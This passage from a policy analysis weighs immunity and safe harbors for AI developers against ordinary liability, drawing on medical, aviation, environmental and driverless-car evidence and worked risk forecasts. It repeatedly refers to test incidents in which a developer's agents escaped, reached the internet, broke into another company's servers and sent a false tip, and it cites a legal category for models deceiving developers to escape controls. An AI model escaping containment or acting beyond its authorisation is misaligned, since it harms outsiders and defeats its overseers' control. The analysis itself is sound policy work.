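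The standard that courts apply may matter more than the amount they award. Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, estimated that existing liability improves care modestly at most. But when states held doctors to a higher clinical standard, preventable complications fell in areas where care had been poor. Malpractice law largely judges doctors by what other doctors do, so it does little to correct bad habits they all share. If judges measured AI developers against one another, liability would likewise do little to correct carelessness common to all of them. Immunity would then remove little pressure to be careful, but a legislature could make developers much more careful by writing a stricter standard into law.

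### A developer is not a bystander

Good Samaritan statutes usually protect only rescuers who did not create the emergency and earn nothing by helping. A developer would be excluded on both grounds, because it chooses to run the test and hopes to profit from the model. A driver who hits a pedestrian can't escape liability for the crash by giving first aid afterwards, and OpenAI's position in July was closer to that driver's than to a passer-by's.

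The comparison does support protecting outsiders who help to contain an escape. For example, a volunteer security researcher who notices runaway agents on a company's servers might hesitate to shut them down for fear of being sued for accidentally deleting some of the company's data. The agents could spread during the delay. Immunity for the researcher's ordinary mistakes would reduce safety very little, and the developer could still be liable for the damage.

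Doctors resemble AI developers more than rescuers do, since doctors are paid and take risks deliberately. But a licensing board can end a doctor's career, medical training instils norms that don't depend on the courts, and doctors meet the people they might injure. The engineers who run AI tests have no licensing board and will probably never meet the outsiders their agents endanger. The military study therefore supports immunity only where comparable licensing and discipline already exist.

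### Defensive paperwork and real precautions

Some AI safety work, like an unnecessary medical scan, probably protects against lawsuits more than it protects the public. Lawyers may reword internal warnings so they look better in court, or a team may repeat a standard evaluation whose result nobody doubts. If immunity ended such work, the public would lose very little.

Other measures make accidents less likely, just as counting sponges and instruments before closing a wound makes surgeons less likely to leave one inside a patient. They include checking before each run that agents can't reach the internet, removing real passwords from the test computers, and employing someone who can stop the run.

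It isn't always obvious whether a measure is a real precaution or just legal paperwork, because useful precautions such as surgical checklists are paperwork too. A log of every run is a real precaution if someone reads it and can act on it, but it is close to worthless if it exists only for the lawyers. It helps to ask whether a measure's result could lead the team to change or stop the test.

AI testing probably has fewer useless precautions to cut than medicine does. Patients and their insurers pay for an unnecessary scan, and the doctor may earn money from it. A developer pays for its own precautions and loses time to its rivals while carrying them out, so it already has good reason to drop the useless ones. The evidence on caesareans suggests that people who fear lawsuits less do more of whatever is profitable or convenient. A developer racing its rivals would likely run larger tests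 with less preparation.

Defensive behaviour can also mean avoiding risky work altogether, as when a surgeon turns away difficult patients. An AI developer might skip a dangerous test that the public needs. Some medical evidence supports this worry. One study that Courtemanche and Garuccio review found that damage caps attracted more doctors to specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, but not to other specialties. However, those doctors remained liable for their patients' medical bills and lost earnings. A legislature worried about skipped tests could similarly cap damages for pain and suffering and leave the rest of the developer's liability in place. Such a cap would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face, whose losses were financial.

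## Whether immunity makes developers report more incidents

An AI developer that fears lawsuits may say as little as possible about its accidents. Supporters of immunity expect it to lead developers to disclose more, so that other companies can avoid the same accidents. Opponents reply that a lawsuit is often the only way to find out what a company knew. There is good evidence for both claims.

### How lawsuits hide information and how they reveal it

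Victims can learn from an incident report who harmed them, and their lawyers can use its dates and details. The report can also prove what the company knew. If OpenAI had continued the exam after reporting in June that an agent had reached the internet, Hugging Face could have used the report to argue that OpenAI was reckless. Recklessness would defeat the immunity in both the RISE Act and the Illinois bill. A company that never looks into a strange log entry doesn't create this kind of evidence.

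Something similar already happens after ordinary hacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods did more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with break-ins. They found that law firms often direct the investigation so that its findings count as confidential legal advice. Some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a final report. The company's own engineers may then never learn how the hackers got in.

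But lawsuits also uncover what companies and regulators have missed or hidden. In 2014 General Motors began recalling 2.6 million cars whose ignition switch could slip, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. Some GM engineers had known about the switch for a decade, and the federal safety regulator had twice decided against a formal investigation. Much of the crucial evidence came from a suit by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in 2010. Their expert took switches apart and discovered that GM had changed the design without changing the part number.

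Lawsuits are an unreliable source of information, though. GM first settled the Meltons' case on confidential terms, as many defendants do. Suits also usually start only after someone has been hurt, so they rarely reveal near misses.

Blanket immunity would give a developer less reason to hide an accident, but victims would lose their power to demand its files. The developer would also gain nothing by reporting the accident, and could still lose customers by doing so.

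### What a developer gains by reporting

The hypothetical developer from the earlier example has an accident that does $100 million of harm to outsiders. If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay $30 million in damages, because many victims will never trace the harm to it. If it reports the accident, victims will know whom to sue, and it expects to pay, say, $80 million. Under ordinary liability, reporting the accident therefore raises its expected damages by $50 million.

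| Law | Damages if silent | Damages if it reports | Does the law reward reporting? | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 30 | 80 | No | 3.3% |
| Blanket immunity | 0 | 0 | No | 6.7% |
| Full immunity for reported accidents | 30 | 0 | Yes | 6.7% |
| Reduced damages for reported accidents | 30 | 25 | Yes | 3.6% |

A developer with full immunity for reported accidents will report one unless the bad publicity would cost it more than $30 million. But because it knows before the test that reporting an accident would let it escape all damages, it takes no more care than under blanket immunity. Reducing the damages for reported accidents to $25 million, instead of waiving them, avoids most of this loss of care. The developer still saves money by reporting, but only if the bad publicity costs less than $5 million.

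Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows that if people who report pay slightly less than they would expect to pay by staying silent, they report and the law still deters them almost as much as before. But officials rarely know how likely a silent company is to be caught. Where that chance is very small, even a large discount won't produce a report. If victims of this developer could trace only 2 per cent of the harm, silence would cost it $2 million, and it would not come forward if reporting cost more than that.

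### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it adds a report to its public database. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

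In return for a report, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension that a pilot would otherwise face for breaking a flying rule. It can still record the violation. The pilot has to meet several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
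- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Under these terms, the first stage of OpenAI's trouble, when an agent reached the internet in late May, was a near miss and could have qualified for protection if reported within ten days. The second stage, the July break-in, harmed another company, so it would probably have counted as an accident and received no protection.

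The number of reports shows that pilots find the offer attractive, but not how many they would have filed without it. Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament made aviation reports confidential and protected people who filed them within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. It also made it an offence not to report certain events. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 a year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

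An increase that large is hard to attribute to chance. Some of it must reflect the new penalty for not reporting, a publicity campaign, and reports of small events that nobody had thought worth mentioning before. Still, controllers had evidently not been reporting many incidents.

Both schemes protect individuals from discipline but do not change the airline's liability to passengers. An equivalent for AI would protect engineers from being fired for reporting an escape, without giving the developer immunity from lawsuits. Engineers would also need to trust the organization that receives their reports. METR depends on the cooperation of the companies it investigates, whereas NASA does not depend on the cooperation of any one pilot.

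### Companies that turn themselves in

The EPA's Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, rewards companies for reporting their own violations, unlike its pandemic policy, which excused them for failing to report. A company that discovers its own violation can avoid the entire part of the fine that is based on how serious the violation was. It has to tell the EPA within 21 days and normally correct the problem within 60. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law.

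The full discount applies only if the company found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance programme. If it found the violation by chance, the discount is 75 per cent. Unlike a simple amnesty, this gives companies a reason to look for violations. The policy excludes repeat offences, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations that the company was legally required to monitor for.

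In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined who used it. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations, which supports the case for a safe harbor. But they were also more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected or taken enforcement action against them. Leniency seems to work best on companies that think they might be caught, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

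In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed their violations went on to comply better and pollute less, which suggests they weren't disclosing only to win goodwill. The EPA also inspected these facilities less often, which Toffel and Short thought was justified. However, the facilities chose to take part, so some of the improvement may be due to managers who had already decided to clean up.

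Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) is less encouraging. They compared violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself, and the disclosed ones were typically minor, often involving missing paperwork. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations, or the EPA may have been better at finding them first. Either way, an AI agency that received hundreds of reports under a similar scheme could still be missing the incidents that matter most.

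Cartels are harder to detect than pollution, and leniency has led their members to report serious cases. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised immunity from criminal charges to the first company to confess to a price-fixing conspiracy before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member of a cartel knows that another could confess first and leave it to be prosecuted. A developer testing alone has no partner who might report it, although an employee or an outside evaluator might.

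The cartel member that confesses still has to compensate its customers. Since 2004 it has been able to reduce that bill by helping them with their case. It then owes only the actual damages from its own sales, while other members can owe three times the damages from the whole cartel's sales. This is the closest real equivalent to the reduced bill in the example, and the discount depends on helping the victims. It doesn't seem to have brought in many more confessions, perhaps because immunity from prosecution was already attractive enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2011 that the number of successful applicants had hardly changed.

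### Laws that protect less than people fear

Some laws protect a person who speaks up against only one possible consequence. For example, in almost every American state, someone who calls an ambulance for a drug overdose has some protection from drug charges. The GAO's *Drug Misuse* (2021) reviewed 17 studies of these laws. The studies had some limitations, but overall they suggested that states with these laws had fewer opioid deaths and that people who knew about the law were more likely to call.

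Many people don't know that the law protects those who call for help during an overdose, and neither do many police officers. Some states block prosecution but not arrest, and a caller on probation may still go to prison. In a survey in Washington state, 88 per cent of opiate users said they would be more likely to call for help now that they knew about the law. Saying this in a survey is easier than calling during an overdose, but the finding suggests that a legislature has to publicise a safe harbor as well as pass it.

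Large AI developers have lawyers who will read the statute, so publicizing the immunity matters less for them than gaps in what it covers. A developer protected from federal fines may still decide not to report an incident because a state attorney general could sue.

Medical apology laws protect a doctor's apology but leave the doctor liable for the injury. By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had barred patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Supporters hoped that doctors would be more open and that patients would sue less. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested whether patients did sue less, using eight years of claims against 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty.

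Apology laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment among doctors who did not regularly operate, but had no substantial effect on surgeons. This is probably because an apology alerts patients to mistakes they would never have noticed, which they can then prove with other evidence. Surgical errors are often obvious without an apology. The study did not count apologies, so it can't show directly that doctors disclosed more. If they did, the laws left them worse off legally for being honest, and they would probably become more guarded as they learned this.

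Openness may not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010) that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. The hospitals disclosed their errors without any immunity and paid the patients they had harmed. An AI developer could similarly offer to compensate Hugging Face for harm it caused.

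### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars lawsuits against companies for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack with the government or other companies, provided that they follow the Act's procedures, such as removing irrelevant personal data. The Act also protects companies from antitrust claims over this sharing.

The immunity covers only the sharing of information, so OpenAI could have described how its agents broke in without being sued for the description, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in. The Act doesn't require anyone to share, so it relies on companies seeing some benefit in sharing.

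Immunity evidently has not always been enough to sustain information sharing through official channels. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the government's automated sharing service had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of threat indicators shared through it fell by 93 per cent, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The legal protection did not change over this period. The figures leave out what companies share through private channels.

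The Act was due to last ten years and lapsed at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute. Congress revived it in November and has since kept it going with short extensions. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) gives the current expiry date as 11 December 2026. The Next Web's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026) says instead that the protections lapsed in January. It probably mistakes an earlier deadline for the current one, since The Next Web also reported in November that the law would expire the following month, and Cybersecurity Dive's *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026) still describes expiry as a possibility.

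The six-week gap in the autumn of 2025 could be a useful natural experiment, but no study seems to have measured sharing during it. If sharing did fall, companies may just have been waiting for Congress to restore the protection.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Fear of being sued is only one reason companies conceal incidents. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

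Federal rules already required Cruise to report such crashes. Its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. At the meetings, staff played a video of the crash over a faulty connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise's leaders intended to deceive them.

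California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The company later paid $1.5 million to the federal safety agency and $112,500 to a state regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing the permits did far more damage than these payments, which were small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

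Immunity from private suits would probably not have made Cruise more open. The pedestrian already knew that the car had injured her, and her lawyers could have obtained the full video. Cruise had more to fear from regulators and the public, who could take its cars off the road. Similarly, a developer may hide an escape because it fears a ban on testing or a rival using the escape in advertisements, even if it is immune from damages. Heavy penalties for false or incomplete reports would address that kind of concealment better than immunity, and no safe harbor should waive them.

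### Which AI incidents developers must report

AI developers often disclose incidents without a legal duty to do so, but they can be slow. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other companies revealed similar escapes, often weeks or months after they happened. Independent researchers had found some of them first.

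California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
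- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold, so OpenAI had no duty under this law to tell the state. The visa forms and the false murder tip physically hurt nobody, so they presumably did not meet it either.

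From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But if New York officials interpret "critical incidents" as California's did, they will only learn sooner about events that almost never happen. Lowering the threshold to cover any escape onto an outsider's computers would increase disclosure more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

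Deadlines also fail when the developer hasn't noticed the event. The false tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for more than two months. If the deadline runs from discovery, developers who monitor poorly get more time to report. The FAA's ten-day deadline starts when the pilot should have known about the event, and an AI law could use the same wording. Courts would then have to decide how closely a reasonable developer reads its logs.

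The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for AI incidents in October 2026. The practices may help companies describe incidents in comparable terms. None of these federal agencies can block a lawsuit, and none has general power to fine a developer for a testing accident, so the practices don't change what a developer risks by reporting one.

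The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has called for governments to pilot safe harbors for reporting. A trial is a sensible way to start, because none of the evidence above comes from AI companies. Governments should judge the trial by the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the developer had already reported. The total number of reports is a worse measure, because it could rise if developers were more honest or if they had more accidents.

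### The task force's 12 months of leniency

In November 2026 several headlines suggested that the US government was about to offer developers this kind of protection. President Trump's AI task force had advised regulators to be lenient for at least 12 months with companies that report incidents. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) described this as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, also described it as relief for AI companies.

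The better-sourced accounts suggest that immunity would go to the companies under attack, not to AI developers. Constantin's summary of a Reuters report on the task force's 12 November meeting describes two separate ideas: national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and a way for banks, energy firms and emergency services to admit to vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) draws the same distinction from the same report.

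The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also understood the 12 months to be for companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks", in the words of Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Emergent's account, by contrast, deserves less weight because it dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November, which was a Saturday.

Emergent also says the advice reverses the task force's position from October, when the task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the leniency is mainly for victims, the advice does not reverse that position. The task force was still working on reporting standards for developers at the same meeting.

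The advice may still cover AI developers. It applies to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, which clearly includes a developer that reports a hack of its own computers. OpenAI could argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was also a cybersecurity incident and that it reported the attack in good faith, and nothing in the published accounts rules this out. It would be much harder to call the visa applications and the false tip cybersecurity incidents, since neither involved a breach of anyone's security.

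The White House turned the advice into a memo to federal agencies on 7 December. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the memo directs them to "immediately review their existing policies" and find lawful ways to encourage voluntary reports. *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (Shahid, 2026) calls it a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the 2015 Act. It also quotes Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, addressing the memo to owners of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", which again could include AI developers. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the memo covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Most known AI testing incidents of 2026 fit that description.

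No agency seems to have granted relief by 8 December. It is also unclear whether the 12 months are a minimum period of leniency, as Newsroom America describes them, or the time agencies have to prepare their measures, as 정 reports. If 정 is right, a company that reports an incident this winter might have no protection until late 2027, and its lawyers would be right to advise it to wait before reporting.

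Even generous measures would offer only regulatory relief from federal agencies, so Hugging Face and California could still sue. Blocking those cases would normally take an act of Congress. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects to such a proposal in the Senate, which would limit both major technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. If those limits applied whether or not a company reported anything, they would remove much of the threat that makes the agencies' leniency valuable to companies.

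Like the more successful schemes, the memo still requires companies to fix the weaknesses they report. The aviation and pollution schemes also set a deadline for reporting and exclude cases of serious harm, but the press accounts of the memo mention neither provision. Agencies could add both when they write their own rules.

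## Forecasting the effect of a given shield, and the conditions that change it

No government seems to have shielded an AI developer from lawsuits and measured the result, so a forecast has to start with evidence from other groups that lawmakers have shielded. Those groups differ from AI developers in ways that affect how much immunity changes how careful they are.

| Group | Who gets hurt | Own stake | Other regulators | Ability to pay | Rivalry | Can others observe care? |
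|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Themselves and other road users | Their own lives | Police, licensing offices | Low without insurance | None | Partly, on the road |
| Vaccine makers | People who take the vaccine | Sales | FDA, from the first human trial | High, but claims once dwarfed sales | Moderate | Mostly |
| Small-aircraft makers | Pilots, passengers, people below | Sales | Federal aviation regulators | Limited | Moderate | Mostly, in the design |
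| Rescuers | The person they help | Small | None | Low | None | Rarely |
| Doctors and hospitals | Patients | Licences, reputation | Licensing boards, inspectors | Good, through insurance | Mild | Partly, from records |
| AI developers | Often outsiders | Customers, staff, lost time | None that approves tests | High for the largest, low for start-ups | Intense | Hardly |

Hospitals with capped damages are the best guide to how immunity would affect AI developers' care during testing. Like developers, hospitals set safety budgets in advance, and a cap covers all their patients, as immunity would cover all of a developer's tests. Researchers can also compare states that adopted caps with states that didn't. Vaccine and aircraft makers are less useful guides, even though they design products as AI developers do, because there is no clear evidence of how their legal shields changed the care they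 took. Drivers and rescuers are also weaker comparisons, because drivers make many of their mistakes without thinking about the law and hardly anyone has measured how well rescuers help.

Preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the states that capped damages, although something other than the caps may have contributed. Full immunity for AI testing would probably have a larger effect, because hospitals were still liable for patients' medical bills and lost wages and still answered to licensing boards and inspectors. Patients who distrust one hospital can also often choose another, a choice Hugging Face did not have. The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a developer may owe outsiders little even without immunity.

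### A worked forecast

We can make a forecast from guesses about a developer by using the formula from the earlier worked example, risk = 2/T, where T is what the developer expects to lose in an accident, in millions of dollars. Suppose the developer has $30 million of its own at stake and expects to pay $30 million in damages and $10 million in fines. These figures are invented to illustrate the method, so the results don't predict any real company's accident rate.

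| Shield | T | Safety spending | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 2.5 | 2.9% |
| Fines waived | 60 | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| Damages waived | 40 | 1.4 | 5.0% |
| Both waived | 30 | 0.8 | 6.7% |

A sandbox like the one in Texas waives only fines. This developer's neighbours lose much more under a bill that waives damages by blocking private suits but leaves penalties in place.

A forecaster can find which input matters most by halving and doubling each one in turn and recalculating how much the risk rises when the law waives both damages and fines.

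| Input changed | Risk today | Risk with both waived | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 6.7% | 3.8 |
| Own stake 15 | 3.6% | 10% | 6.4 |
| Own stake 60 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| Damages 15 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.0 |
| Damages 60 | 2.0% | 6.7% | 4.7 |
| Fines 5 | 3.1% | 6.7% | 3.6 |
| Fines 20 | 2.5% | 6.7% | 4.2 |

The developer's own stake matters most by far. With a stake of 15, an immune developer takes no precautions, so its risk reaches the full 10 per cent.

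The developer's own stake is also the hardest input to estimate. Expected damages are easier to estimate. If a court would compensate $60 million of a $100 million loss, and victims trace the harm, sue and win half the time, expected damages are $30 million. Estimating the own stake requires looking at what companies lost after earlier accidents, excluding anything that courts or regulators took from them.

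The hospital evidence suggests that the example may exaggerate the effect of immunity. In the formula, waiving damages raises this developer's risk by 75 per cent, from 2.9 to 5 per cent. A rise of 10 to 15 per cent, as in the hospitals, would take it only to between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent. Damage caps remove only part of what a hospital owes, so full immunity would probably raise the risk to between 3.3 and 5 per cent. That range depends on the invented starting point, but the proportional increases may be a reasonable guide.

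Two further adjustments to the forecast can be large. The first is for how risk responds to safety spending: if risk fell in inverse proportion to spending, waiving both damages and fines would raise it by 53 per cent instead of 133 per cent. The second is for the number of test series, because the formula gives the risk for only one. A developer that runs ten series a year today can expect about 0.3 accidents a year. If it is shielded from both kinds of liability and expands to 15 series, it can expect about one a year.

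### Driverless cars: testing under ordinary liability

Companies have tested driverless cars on public roads for years without general immunity from lawsuits. Their record shows how much care ordinary liability has produced, but not what effect immunity would have.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. When it registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the design left emergency braking to the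 employee behind the wheel, who had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber had weakened several safeguards that might have prevented the crash. It switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The previous autumn it had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the footage. Its few checks in the ten months before the crash had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan.

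The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

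Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, with two people in each car, alarms for inattentive operators and Volvo's braking system switched on. It also set up a safety department. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have braked in time to avoid the crash. Uber could have kept the second operator and started regular checks of the footage before anyone died, because neither needed new technology.

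Under the earlier model, a company would first cut precautions that cost money on every run, such as the second operator. Removing that person also let Uber do more testing, so care fell while activity rose. Uber made this change while injured people could sue. It reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*), and prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

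A defender of liability could reply that Uber faced too little of it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) found that the makers escaped all liability in most cases involving Uber's and Tesla's automated vehicles. No jury held Tesla liable for a crash involving Autopilot until August 2025. If companies expected to win such cases, liability added little to T, so immunity would have removed little from it.

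Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has operated under similar tort law with much better results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The difference was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent.

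The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits. The cars did not use freeways during the study and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo reports similar figures for a longer period. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Because these results come from a commercial service, they are better evidence of the finished product's safety than of how carefully Waymo tested it.

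Waymo has also had trouble fixing known faults. In late 2025 it updated its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations under federal review happened after the update. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to suspend freeway rides nationwide for more than two months. Two recalls that month covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

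Uber and Waymo faced broadly the same liability but behaved very differently, so liability does not guarantee care, and Waymo's record doesn't prove that liability made it careful. Permits may explain some of Waymo's caution. California can take cars off the road within days, and a law that blocked only suits and fines would leave that power in place. An AI developer needs no permit to test a model, so officials have nothing to suspend. They would have to ask a court for an order, as California has done in its case against OpenAI. Waymo's caution may therefore overstate how careful an AI developer's own stake would make it.

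### What insurers cover and exclude

An insured developer doesn't pay all its damages itself, so the forecast depends partly on what its insurance covers. A standard American business liability policy covers accidental injury and property damage but not harm the company intended. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators to approve their own AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

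Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI that performs worse than promised. Such policies are mainly for businesses that sell or use finished products. An escape during a test would fit better under a cyber policy, depending on the wording. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated memo, points out that older cyber and technology policies may cover AI losses by accident because their language is broad. Insurers never included those losses in the price, which gives them a reason to exclude AI at the next renewal.

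The victim may have insurance too. If Hugging Face's insurer paid for the investigation and new servers after the July break-in, it could normally sue OpenAI to recover the money. Immunity would block that suit as well, so the insurer would bear the cost and eventually pass it on to the companies that buy such policies.

Insurers can't yet set premiums that accurately reflect how well a developer tests its AI, because they have few past losses to study and the technology changes between policy renewals. According to *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, two laboratories could pay the same premium even if only one tests its models rigorously, so the careful laboratory would subsidise the careless one. A single fault in widely used software could also produce claims from many policyholders at once, which makes insurers reluctant to offer high coverage limits.

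As in the earlier insurance example, immunity would hardly change how careful an insured developer is if its premium doesn't depend on its precautions. Immunity would matter more to the largest developers, which probably bear most large losses themselves because they are worth far more than any likely policy limit.

### Testing each condition

Sponsors of a shield often offer conditions to make up for the lost liability. The test for each is whether it raises T, forces the developer to spend more, or reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden. The table starts from the invented developer with both damages and fines waived, then adds one condition at a time.

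| Condition added | Assumption | T | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 6.7% |
| Gross negligence exception | Courts require at least $1.5 million of precautions | 30 | 4.7% |
| Compulsory liability insurance | No liability left to insure | 30 | 6.7% |
| Bond | Developer forfeits $20 million after an accident | 50 | 4.0% |
| No-fault fund, equal contributions | Contributions ignore accidents | 30 | 6.7% |
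| No-fault fund, risk-based contributions | An accident adds $30 million to later contributions | 60 | 3.3% |
| State-backed compensation | Taxpayers pay | 30 | 6.7% |
| Outside monitors | They enforce $2.5 million of precautions | 30 | 2.9% |
| Preserved logs | Nothing depends on what they show | 30 | 6.7% |
| Fixed end date | Full liability returns afterwards | 30, then 70 | 6.7%, then 2.9% |

An exception for gross negligence holds companies only to a low standard of care, and they can argue about where that standard lies. Uber's lawyers, for example, could have presented the decision to switch off a car's emergency brake as a technical choice rather than an extreme lapse, because Uber's radar and Volvo's interfered with each other until engineers changed the frequency.

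The exception also gives up one of the most useful features of ordinary negligence law, which is that a court can find a common practice careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat lacked a working radio. Most tugboats lacked one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a cheap precaution that every AI laboratory neglects, but could hardly do so under a gross negligence standard.

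**Insurance or a bond.** Compulsory liability insurance gives victims nothing if the developer has complete immunity, because the insurer would never have to pay. The requirement makes sense only if the law still allows some claims, for example up to a fixed amount. Even then, victims may receive less than the policy's limit, because some policies count legal costs against it. Under such a policy, if a developer with $50 million of cover spent $20 million on lawyers, only $30 million would remain.

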